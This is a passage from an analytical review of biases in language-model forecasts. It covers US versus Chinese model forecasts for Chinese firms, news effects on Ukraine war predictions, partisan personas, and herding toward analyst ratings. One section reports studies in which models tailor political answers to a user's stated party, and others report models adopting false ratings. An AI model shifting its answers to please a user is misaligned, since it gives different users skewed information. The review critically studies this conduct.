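Both can tilt a forecast, though not necessarily in favor of the home side. In the best-documented case, an American model was too optimistic about Chinese companies, apparently because it had missed much of the bad news about them. A study of the war in Ukraine found that English-language material raised models' forecasts of Russian advances. It is much less certain that the material was slanted, because almost none of the advances happened by their deadlines.

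### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and 4,978 Chinese companies

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked two models about 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they call ChatGPT, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model a company's name and ticker symbol, told it to act as a professional financial analyst, and asked for the share price on 31 December 2024. The models also forecast earnings per share. According to the developers, both models' training data ended in mid-2024, so the forecasts were for about six months ahead.

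ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.42 yuan higher than the other model's, a gap equal to 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan a share higher, equal to 68% of average actual earnings. Both models forecast the same companies, so differences between companies can't explain these gaps.

ChatGPT was also less accurate than DeepSeek. Its price forecasts missed by an average of 1.09 yuan more, or 12.3%. The paper reports that ChatGPT's earnings errors were 68% larger, but that figure is hard to interpret because it implies that DeepSeek missed by an average of 2.7 yuan on earnings that averaged only 0.6. The earnings errors may not be in yuan.

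The averages in the paper are enough to work out approximate signed errors. (They are approximate partly because Cao and colleagues cap extreme values.)

| | Average price forecast (yuan) | Signed error | Average earnings forecast (yuan) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 21.97 | +2.69 | 1.17 | +0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 19.55 | +0.27 | 0.77 | +0.18 |
| ChatGPT, given Chinese news | 18.76 | −0.52 | 0.79 | +0.21 |
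| Actual result | 19.28 | | 0.59 | |

DeepSeek's price forecasts were almost exactly right on average, while ChatGPT's were 14% too high. Both models overestimated earnings, and ChatGPT's average forecast was about double the actual figure. DeepSeek's accuracy on prices may be partly luck, because every forecast was for the same day. Chinese shares rallied in late September 2024 after the government announced stimulus measures. Without that rally, DeepSeek's price forecasts would have been too high as well, though the gap between the two models doesn't depend on it.

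This is the opposite of favouring one's own side. Analysts with an in-group bias expect more of firms run by people like themselves, and investors in most countries hold too many domestic shares, which economists call home bias. A model with a similar bias would have rated foreign companies lower. ChatGPT's forecasts also did not favour American companies more than DeepSeek's did. Across 5,844 of them, ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 15 cents lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

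Zhang (2026), in discussion slides also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, points out that studies of home bias usually compare how one investor treats domestic and foreign assets. The equivalent test would compare ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese firms with its forecasts for American ones. Cao and colleagues show that ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek about Chinese firms, but not that it was more optimistic about Chinese firms than about American ones.

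### How missing bad news makes a forecast too high

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to news coverage. Between June 2022 and June 2024, Chinese media published an average of 26.9 articles about each company, 14.6 of them negative and 12.3 positive. US media published an average of 1.7, slightly more of them positive than negative. A model trained mainly on English-language text would therefore have missed many articles, more of them negative than positive.

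The weighted average that Kay and colleagues used for economists' growth forecasts shows how this could produce optimism. Suppose two models start from a prior of 1.00 yuan in earnings for an ordinary company, and the full news record points to 0.50. A model that has read most of the record gives it a weight of 0.8 and forecasts 0.60, while one that has read very little gives it a weight of 0.2 and forecasts 0.90. The second forecast is too high only because the model stayed close to its prior. If the record had pointed to 1.50, the forecasts would have been 1.40 and 1.10, and the second model would have been too pessimistic.

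The direction of the tilt should therefore depend on which news is missing. To test this, Cao and colleagues scored each company's coverage as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Chinese articles} - \text{US articles}}{\text{Chinese articles} + \text{US articles}}$$

with separate scores for negative and positive news. A score of 1 means that all the coverage was in Chinese media. For companies whose bad news appeared only there, ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan above DeepSeek's. For companies whose good news appeared only there, it was about 0.7 yuan *below*. Earnings forecasts fit less well. The gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.30 yuan when the good news was all in Chinese media, but it didn't reverse, although the paper's introduction describes a reversal for earnings too.

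In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues supplied the missing news by adding summaries of all the Chinese articles about a company to the prompt, with coverage still ending in June 2024. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by an average of 3.2 yuan and its earnings forecasts by 0.38, which made both statistically indistinguishable from DeepSeek's. Its average price forecast also moved closer to the actual price, but both models still overestimated earnings by about a third.

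DeepSeek's forecasts barely changed when it received the same summaries. The average price forecast moved by 0.002 yuan, with a standard error of 0.002. Such a small standard error over nearly 5,000 companies suggests that hardly any individual forecast moved either. This is strange, because a longer prompt normally changes a model's numbers a little even when it contains nothing new. Cao and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek had already learned this news in training. They may be right, but the result would have looked the same if DeepSeek had ignored the summaries.

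Perhaps ChatGPT is simply optimistic whenever it sees a Chinese company name. To check, Cao and colleagues invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names. The two models' forecasts for these did not differ significantly, and the uncertainty was small enough to exclude gaps as large as those for real companies. (A summary of the 2025 version by the investment firm Alpha Architect describes the invented companies as having balanced coverage, but they have no coverage at all.)

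Zhang asks how the models can produce meaningful forecasts for companies about which no information exists, and whether this undermines the explanation based on news. It doesn't necessarily, because a model with no evidence can fall back on its prior. The result suggests that the two models' priors are similar, so the gap for real companies would then have to come from the evidence each model had seen. Zhang's other question about this test is harder to answer. Zhang asks how the analysis could control for the size, profitability and past returns of companies that don't exist.

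Two further checks fit the explanation. The gap was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings among Chinese companies whose shares also trade in the United States, which have more information available about them in English. Allowing both models to search the web reduced the gap by 78% and 74%. This second check is weak because both models came out in 2025, after the date they were forecasting, so an unrestricted search could have found the actual share price. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of leakage in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*.

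Leakage could also explain some of DeepSeek's accuracy, if its training data included Chinese news from after its stated cutoff. But leakage would not so easily explain why news from before July 2024 brought ChatGPT's forecasts into line, so missing information remains the better explanation for most of the gap.

The result may not generalise because, as Zhang notes, it comes from one pair of models. However, a somewhat smaller gap also appeared with a small version of GPT-5 and in forecasts for June 2025. Zhang also calculates that DeepSeek's price forecasts missed by an average of 8.8 yuan, more than 40% of the average forecast price. Forecasts this inaccurate are of little use to an investor even without a tilt.

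The tilt may have spread to human analysts. Cao and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, US-based analysts became more optimistic about Chinese firms relative to China-based analysts, by 0.4% of the share price. They found no significant change for American firms, but that estimate is too imprecise to be a useful comparison. They don't know which analysts used ChatGPT, and they call the evidence suggestive.

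### Forecasting Russian advances in Ukraine

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* tests the effect of news sources by varying what the same model reads. It covers 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026, and about 93,000 predictions. Sixty-five of the questions concern territory, such as whether Russia will control a particular town by a deadline, and 46 concern diplomacy. The models predicted each market's price at intervals of up to seven days.

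Each model made its predictions with five different sets of information. The table compares its average absolute error on the territorial questions with that of a forecaster who assumed the price would stay the same for a week. Negative numbers mean the model did better.

| Information supplied | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market description and current price | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% |
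| The same, with a price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% |
| Description and price, with English news | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% |
| Chart, English news, war map and traders' comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% |
| All of these, with Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% |

With only the description and current price, the three models' forecasts averaged 2.0 points above the price a week later, a tilt toward Russian capture. With the full English-language package, the tilt grew to 3.4 points. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini Pro (2.4 points) and GPT-5-mini (1.4 points), but not for Gemini Flash (0.5 points).

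The paper attributes this increase to English news, but the package also contained a chart, a map of the war and comments from people betting on the outcome. The news articles alone raised Gemini Pro's relative error by 2.4 percentage points, while the whole package raised it by 12. Most of that model's added error therefore came from the other material or from its combination with the articles.

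The paper measures the models' tilts against Polymarket's prices, which themselves overstated Russian gains by 3.5 points. Measured against what happened, the tilts would be roughly 5.5 and 6.9 points. The paper describes the models as "nearly matching" the market's overestimate when their tilt reaches 3.4 points, but the 3.4 points are measured from the market's prices and the market's 3.5 points from the actual outcomes.

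Some of the 2.0-point tilt may come from falling prices rather than views about Russia. Only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes", and prices in the other 62 eventually fell to zero, so a model that repeated today's price would tend to be too high a week later. Consistent with this, the tilt was slightly negative for forecasts six hours or one day ahead, and only 0.2 points for three days ahead. The 1.4-point increase is better supported, because prices followed the same path whatever a model had read, so the added material must have raised the forecasts.

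### Would any upward revision have been wrong?

The paper's central claim is that English-language coverage is itself biased toward expecting Russian success. Its main evidence is that when the English package raised a forecast of capture, the revision was wrong 64 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

But when most prices are falling, the benchmark for raised forecasts should be the rate at which prices fall, not 50%. Suppose prices fall in 70 of every 100 forecasting periods, and each forecast is raised or lowered at random. The raised forecasts will be wrong 70% of the time. An error rate close to that benchmark would show that the package was uninformative, and only a clearly higher one would show that it was misleading.

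One of the paper's controls is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data extended past the dates when the markets resolved. Without news, it predicted prices 10.4% better than assuming no change. But when the English package raised its forecasts, the revisions were wrong 72% of the time, the same rate as for Gemini Flash. The paper concludes that the fault is in the text, since a lack of information about the outcomes can't explain this model's errors.

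The same result would appear if upward revisions were wrong about 70% of the time for everyone. And on the paper's other measure, knowing the outcomes helped a lot. The English package reduced the control model's advantage only from 10.4% to 9.4%, but worsened the other three models' relative errors by 6 to 12 percentage points.

A second control reversed the questions, asking whether Russia would *fail* to capture a town. This is a sensible check for a tendency to answer yes, but it can't remove the problem with falling prices, because the price of failure rises whenever the price of capture falls. The diplomatic questions support the paper's view better. The English package did not harm accuracy on those questions, and slightly improved it for Gemini Flash, so extra text doesn't make forecasts worse on every subject. However, the prices of those markets may have moved differently.

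The models' written reasoning was lopsided too. In 444 samples, the phrase "advance into" appeared near Russia 77 times and never near Ukraine. The models considered 60 times what would happen if Russia succeeded, but never what would happen if Ukraine did. The questions were about Russian attacks, so these counts are weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

In the experiment, the English package led the models to predict more Russian captures, which was a mistake in 2025. Showing that English-language coverage exaggerates Russia's chances in general would require a sample with many more towns that fell before the deadline.

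The same difficulty affects the Ukrainian sources, which included 47,009 posts from 16 Telegram channels, official reports of Russian losses and a defence news site. They lowered the average tilt from 3.4 to 3.2 points, reversing more than half of the package's effect on Gemini Flash but only 4% of its effect on Gemini Pro. All three models became somewhat more accurate on territorial questions, but the gains were not statistically significant, and no model did as well as it had with only the description and price. On the diplomatic questions, the two Gemini models' errors grew by about 6%.

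All the added channels presented a Ukrainian point of view. They may have corrected a slant in the English material, or they may have added an opposite slant that happened to help because almost every town held out. If Russia had taken most of the towns, the same sources would probably have made the forecasts worse.

The tilt contributed little to the models' inaccuracy. The square of the average error made up only 2 to 9% of the total squared error. If a 3.4-point tilt accounts for 5% of the squared error, the typical error is about 15 points. The tilt would still matter to someone adding up forecasts for dozens of towns to judge how the war was going.

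### When news helps and when it hurts

The effect of news on accuracy varies widely between subjects. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, first alone and then with up to ten news extracts from before each question was written. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are their average shares of correct yes-or-no answers:

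| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News barely changed overall accuracy, which fell from 64% to 62%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the drop in geopolitics amounts to about one extra mistake per model. The larger changes are more interesting but also rest on very few questions.

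Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news misled the models. First, the models gave too much weight to recent events. One correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but changed its answer after reading about record highs. Second, they treated rumours as evidence. A model confidently and correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading that such an increase was likely. Third, news confused them about what a question meant. Articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show led one model to misread a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme.

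The tariff example suggests another reason why news might raise forecasts of Russian advances. Journalists write about attacks that may succeed and policies that may take effect, and much less about days when nothing changes. A model that treats heavy coverage of an event as evidence that it will happen will overestimate its chance. If most of the questions are about one side's possible victories, the model's forecasts will look tilted toward that side, even when the articles are fair.

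A model can also have plenty of news but lack the one fact that matters. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* gives the example of whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before June 2025. The three models without knowledge of the outcome put the chance at 91 to 95%, on the grounds that he would dress formally for a papal funeral. Their reasoning left out that his military-style clothing was a deliberate wartime statement. The error is very large, but it is hard to say that it favours either side.

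### Opinions are a poor guide to the direction

Studies of models' opinions have found much more bias toward home countries. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked models to agree or disagree with statements about disputes between the United States and China, and with reversed versions of the same statements. On a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. Switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models toward China, by an average of 0.84, while switching to Portuguese had only about a seventh of that effect. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping more highly than other models did, especially in Chinese, although DeepSeek still favoured Western leaders.

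DeepSeek's model was the most pro-Chinese of the 11, but an earlier DeepSeek model gave Chinese companies lower forecasts than ChatGPT did. Language doesn't have an obvious effect on forecasts either. When Cao and colleagues wrote their prompts in Mandarin, the gap between the models narrowed by about a third, but that doesn't show whether either model became more favourable to Chinese companies. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which studied portfolio advice rather than forecasts, found that the answers depended on the model and hardly at all on the country, even though each country's questions were in its own language.

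Models' opinions about Ukraine also lean the opposite way from their forecasts. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war. Subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones gives a balance from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian). The balance was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian, and it favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages tested. The models that overestimated Russian advances were older, so these opinions and forecasts aren't directly comparable.

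## Does a partisan identity in the prompt change a model's forecasts?

A partisan identity in the prompt can change a model's numerical forecasts, but the only direct test with party labels appears to be a pilot of 200 answers about inflation. There is far more evidence that such identities change a model's opinions.

A prompt can introduce a partisan identity by giving the model a persona ("You are a Republican") or by revealing the user's own politics. A user who assigns a persona has asked the model to play a part and may want a different answer, but a user who only mentions their own politics has not asked for a different forecast.

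### Republican and Democratic personas

*Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) put the questions of the New York Federal Reserve's household survey to several models. The main experiment used 7,580 personas based on real respondents' age, income, education and similar traits, but not their politics. A pilot tested political identity with five prompts, which described a Republican, a Democrat, a Texan, a Californian or nobody in particular, and collected 40 answers to each. The Republican prompt produced consistently higher point forecasts of inflation than the others. The paper shows the difference only in a graph of the distributions, so its size in percentage points is unknown.

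The pilot also asked the models to divide 100% probability among ranges of possible inflation. The personas made little difference to these answers. The models spread the probability fairly evenly across the ranges with every persona, so the answers may have been too vague to reveal a partisan gap.

Zarifhonarvar points out that real Republicans also expect higher inflation than Democrats when a Democrat is president. But the pilot included no test under a Republican president, so a model that always made Republicans expect higher inflation would have given the same result. The paper's comparison with survey data is also weak, because it uses Texans and Californians to stand for Republicans and Democrats, and the two states differ in much more than politics. In 2023 the median Texan expected 5.5% inflation over the next year and the median Californian expected 4.5%.

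A persona can also raise a forecast without mentioning a party. In another of Zarifhonarvar's pilots, one-year inflation forecasts averaged 4.1% with ordinary household personas and 3.4% without them. Households tend to overestimate inflation, so the models may have been imitating them. Comparing a Republican persona with no persona therefore mixes the effect of the party with the effect of answering as a member of the public.

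Newer simulations reproduce partisan differences in economic mood quite well. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated American households' answers to the Michigan consumer survey, which asks about their finances and the economy. Around elections and the 2025 tariffs, the simulated Republicans and Democrats moved as much as 39 index points apart.

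Lin and colleagues then surveyed 1,034 real adults three times between September and November 2026, after the model's training data ended. The simulation predicted how each group's confidence would change, using only the first round of answers and later public news. Democrats and Republicans moved 11.2 points apart over a period that included the Democrats' midterm victory. Across 14 comparisons between groups, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.93, or 0.77 without the three partisan comparisons.

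The predictions for individuals were much weaker. After accounting for each person's starting point, their correlation with the actual changes was 0.089, so they explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast with the much older GPT-3.5. When given demographic personas, the model reproduced differences between British income groups and social classes but matched individual respondents only weakly.

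Lin and colleagues were trying to predict what partisans would say about the economy, so a partisan gap made their simulation more realistic. In a forecast of the economy itself, the same gap would mean that at least one side was wrong. An overall accuracy score would not reveal this gap. When they removed the households' identities and economic circumstances, the error in the national index rose only from 3.84 to 3.85 points, but the simulation lost most of its ability to track differences between groups.

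Models may also imitate one party better than the other. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the answers of 340 people. On a question about vaccine safety, all three models made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. If that also holds for forecasts, a Republican persona will match what Republicans expect less closely than a Democratic persona matches what Democrats expect.

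### Professional personas

Most personas in forecasting research describe a profession rather than a party. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. They gave it 2,368 personas, mostly economists and financial specialists, and compared the results with 100 runs per round without a persona. The average errors differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31), and the error distributions were statistically indistinguishable.

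The forecasts also varied little between personas. For current-year inflation, the typical standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points across personas, compared with 0.16 among the human forecasters.

A partisan persona might still have an effect, since Iadisernia and Camassa removed every persona that expressed an opinion, including a technologist who thought central banks manipulate markets. The prompts also contained the central bank's latest press release and recent economic data, so a persona's biography had little chance to affect the forecast. And 44 of the 50 rounds came from before 2024, a period the model's training data largely covered.

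Other studies have found that professional personas do affect accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa cite an American study by Hansen and colleagues in which removing detailed biographies of the forecasters made forecasts less accurate. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) found that models forecast the labour market better when given practical roles, such as human resources manager, than when given more speculative ones.

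A persona changes a model's forecasts substantially when it implies a view about the quantity being forecast. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, asked Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to forecast American inflation in 2021 from the data available at four dates that year. One persona was an economist who had worked through the high inflation of the 1970s, and another was an economist who had started work in the mid-2000s and had known only low inflation. A neutral prompt gave no career history. Each model answered five times for every combination of persona and date.

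These are the average forecasts for all of 2021 at three of the dates. Actual inflation averaged 6.93%. The last column, calculated from Stevanović's figures, leaves out the months whose inflation was already in the data.

| Data available through | Experienced | Young | Gap, whole year | Gap, remaining months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| March 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | about 2.3 |
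| September 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | about 1.5 |

The neutral prompt's forecast was always between the two personas' forecasts. In January the experienced persona's forecast was 3.1 points too low and the young persona's was 4.5 points too low. The experienced persona did better because 2021 resembled the 1970s, and it would have done worse in a year of 2% inflation.

Both models had learned what happened in 2021 during training. Stevanović argues that this doesn't affect the gap as long as it shifts both personas' forecasts by the same amount, $\lambda$. If $\mu_E$ and $\mu_Y$ are what the experienced and young personas would have forecast without that knowledge, then

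$$(\mu_E + \lambda) - (\mu_Y + \lambda) = \mu_E - \mu_Y$$

Leakage could instead pull each forecast part of the way toward the true figure, which would make the persona effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the personas would have forecast 4% and 2% without leakage, and the model moves each number halfway to the memorized figure of 6.93%. The forecasts become about 5.5% and 4.5%, and the gap shrinks from two points to one. Stevanović also considers whether words such as "stagflation" in the experienced persona's description led the model to draw on articles about 2021, which would make the effect look too large.

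Stevanović's main answer to this objection is that the gap narrowed during the year, as it would if both personas were learning from new data. But by October, nine of the 12 months were already known, so they had to be the same in both forecasts. For the remaining three months, the gap was about 1.5 points, no smaller than in January. The personas clearly affect the forecasts, but there is little sign that new evidence brought the forecasts closer together.

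### Favouring one's own side

Research on attitudes suggests why a party label might affect a forecast. In a study published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, Hu and colleagues asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". According to *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias* (Iyer, 2024), the "we" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive, and the "they" sentences were 115% more likely to be negative. The prompts named no group, so the models had apparently learned a general tendency to describe "us" favorably and "them" unfavorably.

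The bias in favor of "we" and against "they" became much stronger when Hu and colleagues trained three small, older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, "we" sentences were 86% more likely to be positive and "they" sentences were 83% more likely to be negative. Afterward, those figures were 361% and 550%. But chat models trained on human feedback showed less hostility than models trained without it. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026.

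In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) assigned GPT-4o a party affiliation and measured its agreement with six Republican and six Democratic statements on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

The Republican identity raised the model's agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered its agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. Dong and colleagues conclude that bias against the other side is as strong as bias toward one's own. The Democratic identity had smaller effects, partly because the model already agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements that its agreement could not rise much further.

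"Bias against the other side" is a strong name for this result, because the statements concern policies such as abortion and environmental regulation, and someone who adopts a party's platform will naturally reject the opposing one without disliking anybody. Besides naming a party, the prompts assigned the model beliefs about the size of government, and the effects were much smaller when Dong and colleagues used the party label alone.

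A more recent experiment comes closer to testing partisan judgement of the same evidence. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) showed 1,075 posts by Spanish party leaders to 791 personas simulated by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Each persona saw the same text without an author and under each of the three leaders' names. Naming any leader reduced support, but left-leaning personas penalised the centre-left Pedro Sánchez least and right-leaning ones penalised the centre-right Alberto Núñez Feijóo least. The prompts described the personas' values but did not state their place on the left–right scale.

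The personas' preferences were also somewhat out of date. They ranked the leaders in the same order as real voters did in every monthly survey up to June 2024, when the model's training data ended, but the match weakened among right-wing voters from 2025. This could matter a lot for economic forecasts, because partisans' optimism depends on who is in office. A model trained on what Republicans said under President Biden might still forecast high inflation when given a Republican persona, even after a Republican became president.

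Yeste and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dash and colleagues, in which models with political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity, a pattern psychologists call motivated reasoning. A forecaster who reasons this way may dismiss a poll that is unfavorable to their party but accept an equally reliable one that shows it ahead.

If two personas start from different expectations but weigh new evidence in the same way, their forecasts should converge as the evidence accumulates. Under motivated reasoning, each persona discounts evidence that doesn't suit it, so the gap can persist. The persistent gap in the inflation experiment is consistent with motivated reasoning, but it would also appear if the models were simply playing their assigned roles.

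### When the user reveals a party

Language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Kaur's *Echoes of Agreement* found that models consistently changed their political answers to match the position a user had argued for. In this case the model only infers the user's party and is not assigned one of its own.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether this affects the usual measurements of political bias. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three standard political questionnaires. They then repeated the two shorter ones, and the 500 most partisan questions from the longest, with an added sentence about the person asking. One version read: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another described the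 person as a progressive Democrat, and a third as a university researcher who studies AI.

When the prompt gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of the 500 questions, depending on the model. That share rose to 85 to 93% when the prompt gave the identity of a progressive Democrat, and fell to between 14 and 43% when it gave that of a conservative Republican.

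The models' answers moved eight times as far for a conservative questioner as for a progressive one, by Törnberg and Schimmel's preferred measure of distance. They suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. Asked which answer that person wanted to hear on 30 highly partisan questions, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher barely changed the models' answers.

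The evidence that identity affects answers is strong, but the reason for the asymmetry is less certain. A model that already gives mostly Democratic answers has less room to move left than right. Törnberg and Schimmel read the fact that the models furthest to the left moved furthest right for a conservative as a sign of accommodation, but this would happen whenever the models ended up in roughly the same place, whatever caused the shift. The models' guesses that the questioner wanted the Democratic answer may also reflect the answer they were about to give.

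The experiment's questions were about opinions, so it doesn't show that a user's politics changes the probabilities a model gives, but it does show that an audit of forecasts should test for this. A user's party is almost no evidence of who will win the Ohio Senate race. If a model gives Democrats and Republicans different chances for the same candidate, at least one group is getting a worse forecast, and a researcher can measure the difference before the election.

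An audit that leaves out the user's identity could miss the problem. Suppose a model's forecasts for Democratic candidates are accurate on average when the prompt contains no information about the user, but 5 points too high when it identifies the user as a Democrat and 5 points too low when it identifies the user as a Republican. The audit would find no skew, and neither would an average over all users if the two parties were equally represented. But users who mentioned their party would get forecasts skewed in its favor.

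The format of the question may matter too. A formal resolution rule and a request for only a number suggest that the question comes from a researcher or a forecasting tournament, just as multiple-choice options did in the political questionnaires. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes a more natural design for testing political information, in which language models pose as users with different politics and talk with ChatGPT and Grok. The same design would work for forecasts.

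### Imitation or a changed estimate?

Nobody seems to have asked a model the same political forecasting questions with a Democratic identity, a Republican identity and no identity in the prompt, then scored the answers by signed error. Such a test would need questions that resolve after the model's training data ends. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were comparable to standard benchmarks when the prompt presented a past date as the present, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

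The experiment would also need a persona without a party, such as a political independent, to separate the effect of partisanship from the effect of having any persona. The partisan prompts should give only the party's name, because a description of its beliefs could supply the expectation that the researcher hopes to detect.

A few dozen independent questions could be enough to measure a 5-point gap between the Democratic and Republican personas. But measuring how far either persona is from neutral would take hundreds, as it does for any other forecaster.

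Signed errors alone can't distinguish a model that is imitating a partisan from one whose own best estimate has changed. The researcher could separate the two by asking each question in two ways. In one version, they would ask what the persona would forecast. In the other, they would keep the persona but ask for the most accurate probability possible, and explain that the forecast will be scored against the outcome. The table gives hypothetical average errors for two models, with positive numbers favouring the Democrats.

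| Prompt | Model that only imitates | Model whose estimate changes |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | +2 | +2 |
| Democrat, forecast in character | +10 | +10 |
| Republican, forecast in character | −6 | −6 |
| Democrat, most accurate forecast | +2 | +8 |
| Republican, most accurate forecast | +2 | −4 |

The two models look identical until the prompt asks for accuracy. The imitating model then returns to its usual forecast, while the other stays skewed toward its assigned party. That lasting skew would be a serious fault in a forecasting system whose prompt happened to describe a "conservative analyst", because users would expect the model's best estimate.

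Forecasts made in character should be compared with those of real Democrats and Republicans answering the same questions. If real partisans differ by 6 points and the personas by 16, the model exaggerates the partisan gap. When the prompt reveals only the user's party, the model hasn't been asked to play a character, so any consistent difference between the forecasts it gives Democrats and Republicans is a fault.

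## Do language models copy the consensus?

Language models move toward ratings, prices and popularity counts that appear in their prompts, and some adopt a false rating that contradicts the rest of the document. Showing that they move too far is much harder. On prediction-market questions, models would have scored better by repeating the market price, and in one trading experiment they ignored other traders even when following them would have made more money.

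### Copying, updating and agreeing

Suppose a model's own estimate of a company's earnings is $2.00 a share and the analysts' consensus is $2.20. If the two are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best combined forecast is $2.10, so it is sensible for the model to move that far toward the consensus. If it reports $2.18, it has moved too far and is herding.

How far is too far depends on how good the consensus is. With independent errors, the best weight to put on it is

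$$w = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the typical size of the model's own errors and $\sigma_c$ that of the consensus's errors. Equal errors give a weight of 0.5. If the consensus typically misses by only a third as much as the model, the weight is 0.9, and $2.18 is exactly the right forecast.

A model can also come close to the consensus without seeing it, just as analysts who read the same accounts can agree without copying one another. Similar training has the same effect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that a common form of post-training raised the correlation between separate agents' errors by 0.24 to 0.46.

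Telling these cases apart takes two comparisons. Giving the model the consensus in some runs and withholding it in others measures its influence. Comparing the forecasts with the actual results then shows whether that influence was too strong, for instance with the regression

$$A - C = b\,(F - C) + \text{noise}$$

where $A$ is the actual result, $C$ the consensus and $F$ the model's forecast. The slope $b$ is 1 when the model departs from the consensus by the right amount. In the first example, the herding model stays 2 cents below the consensus when it should expect earnings 10 cents below, so $b$ is 5. A slope below 1 means that the forecaster strays too far, as human analysts did in the overshoot test.

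### Analysts' ratings, true and false

For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies. Each report opens with a sentence that rates the share bullish, neutral or bearish, followed by the analysis. They gave nineteen models three versions of every report: the original, one without the opening sentence, and one with a false rating in its place. They asked each model for its own rating.

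The "herding score" is the share of reports on which the model's rating $m_i$ equals the analyst's rating $a_i$, or the false one in the third version:

$$\text{herding score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[m_i = a_i]$$

| Model | True rating shown | Rating removed | False rating shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
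| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

The score's name is misleading in the middle column. GPT-5 matched 87.4% of the ratings without seeing them, so it can't have copied them. Some of the agreement comes from analysts being bullish on 72% of the companies, since a model that always answered "bullish" would score 72%. The rest presumably comes from the reports. Hu and Zhao point out that these also contain the analyst's opinions, which can influence a model even without the opening sentence.

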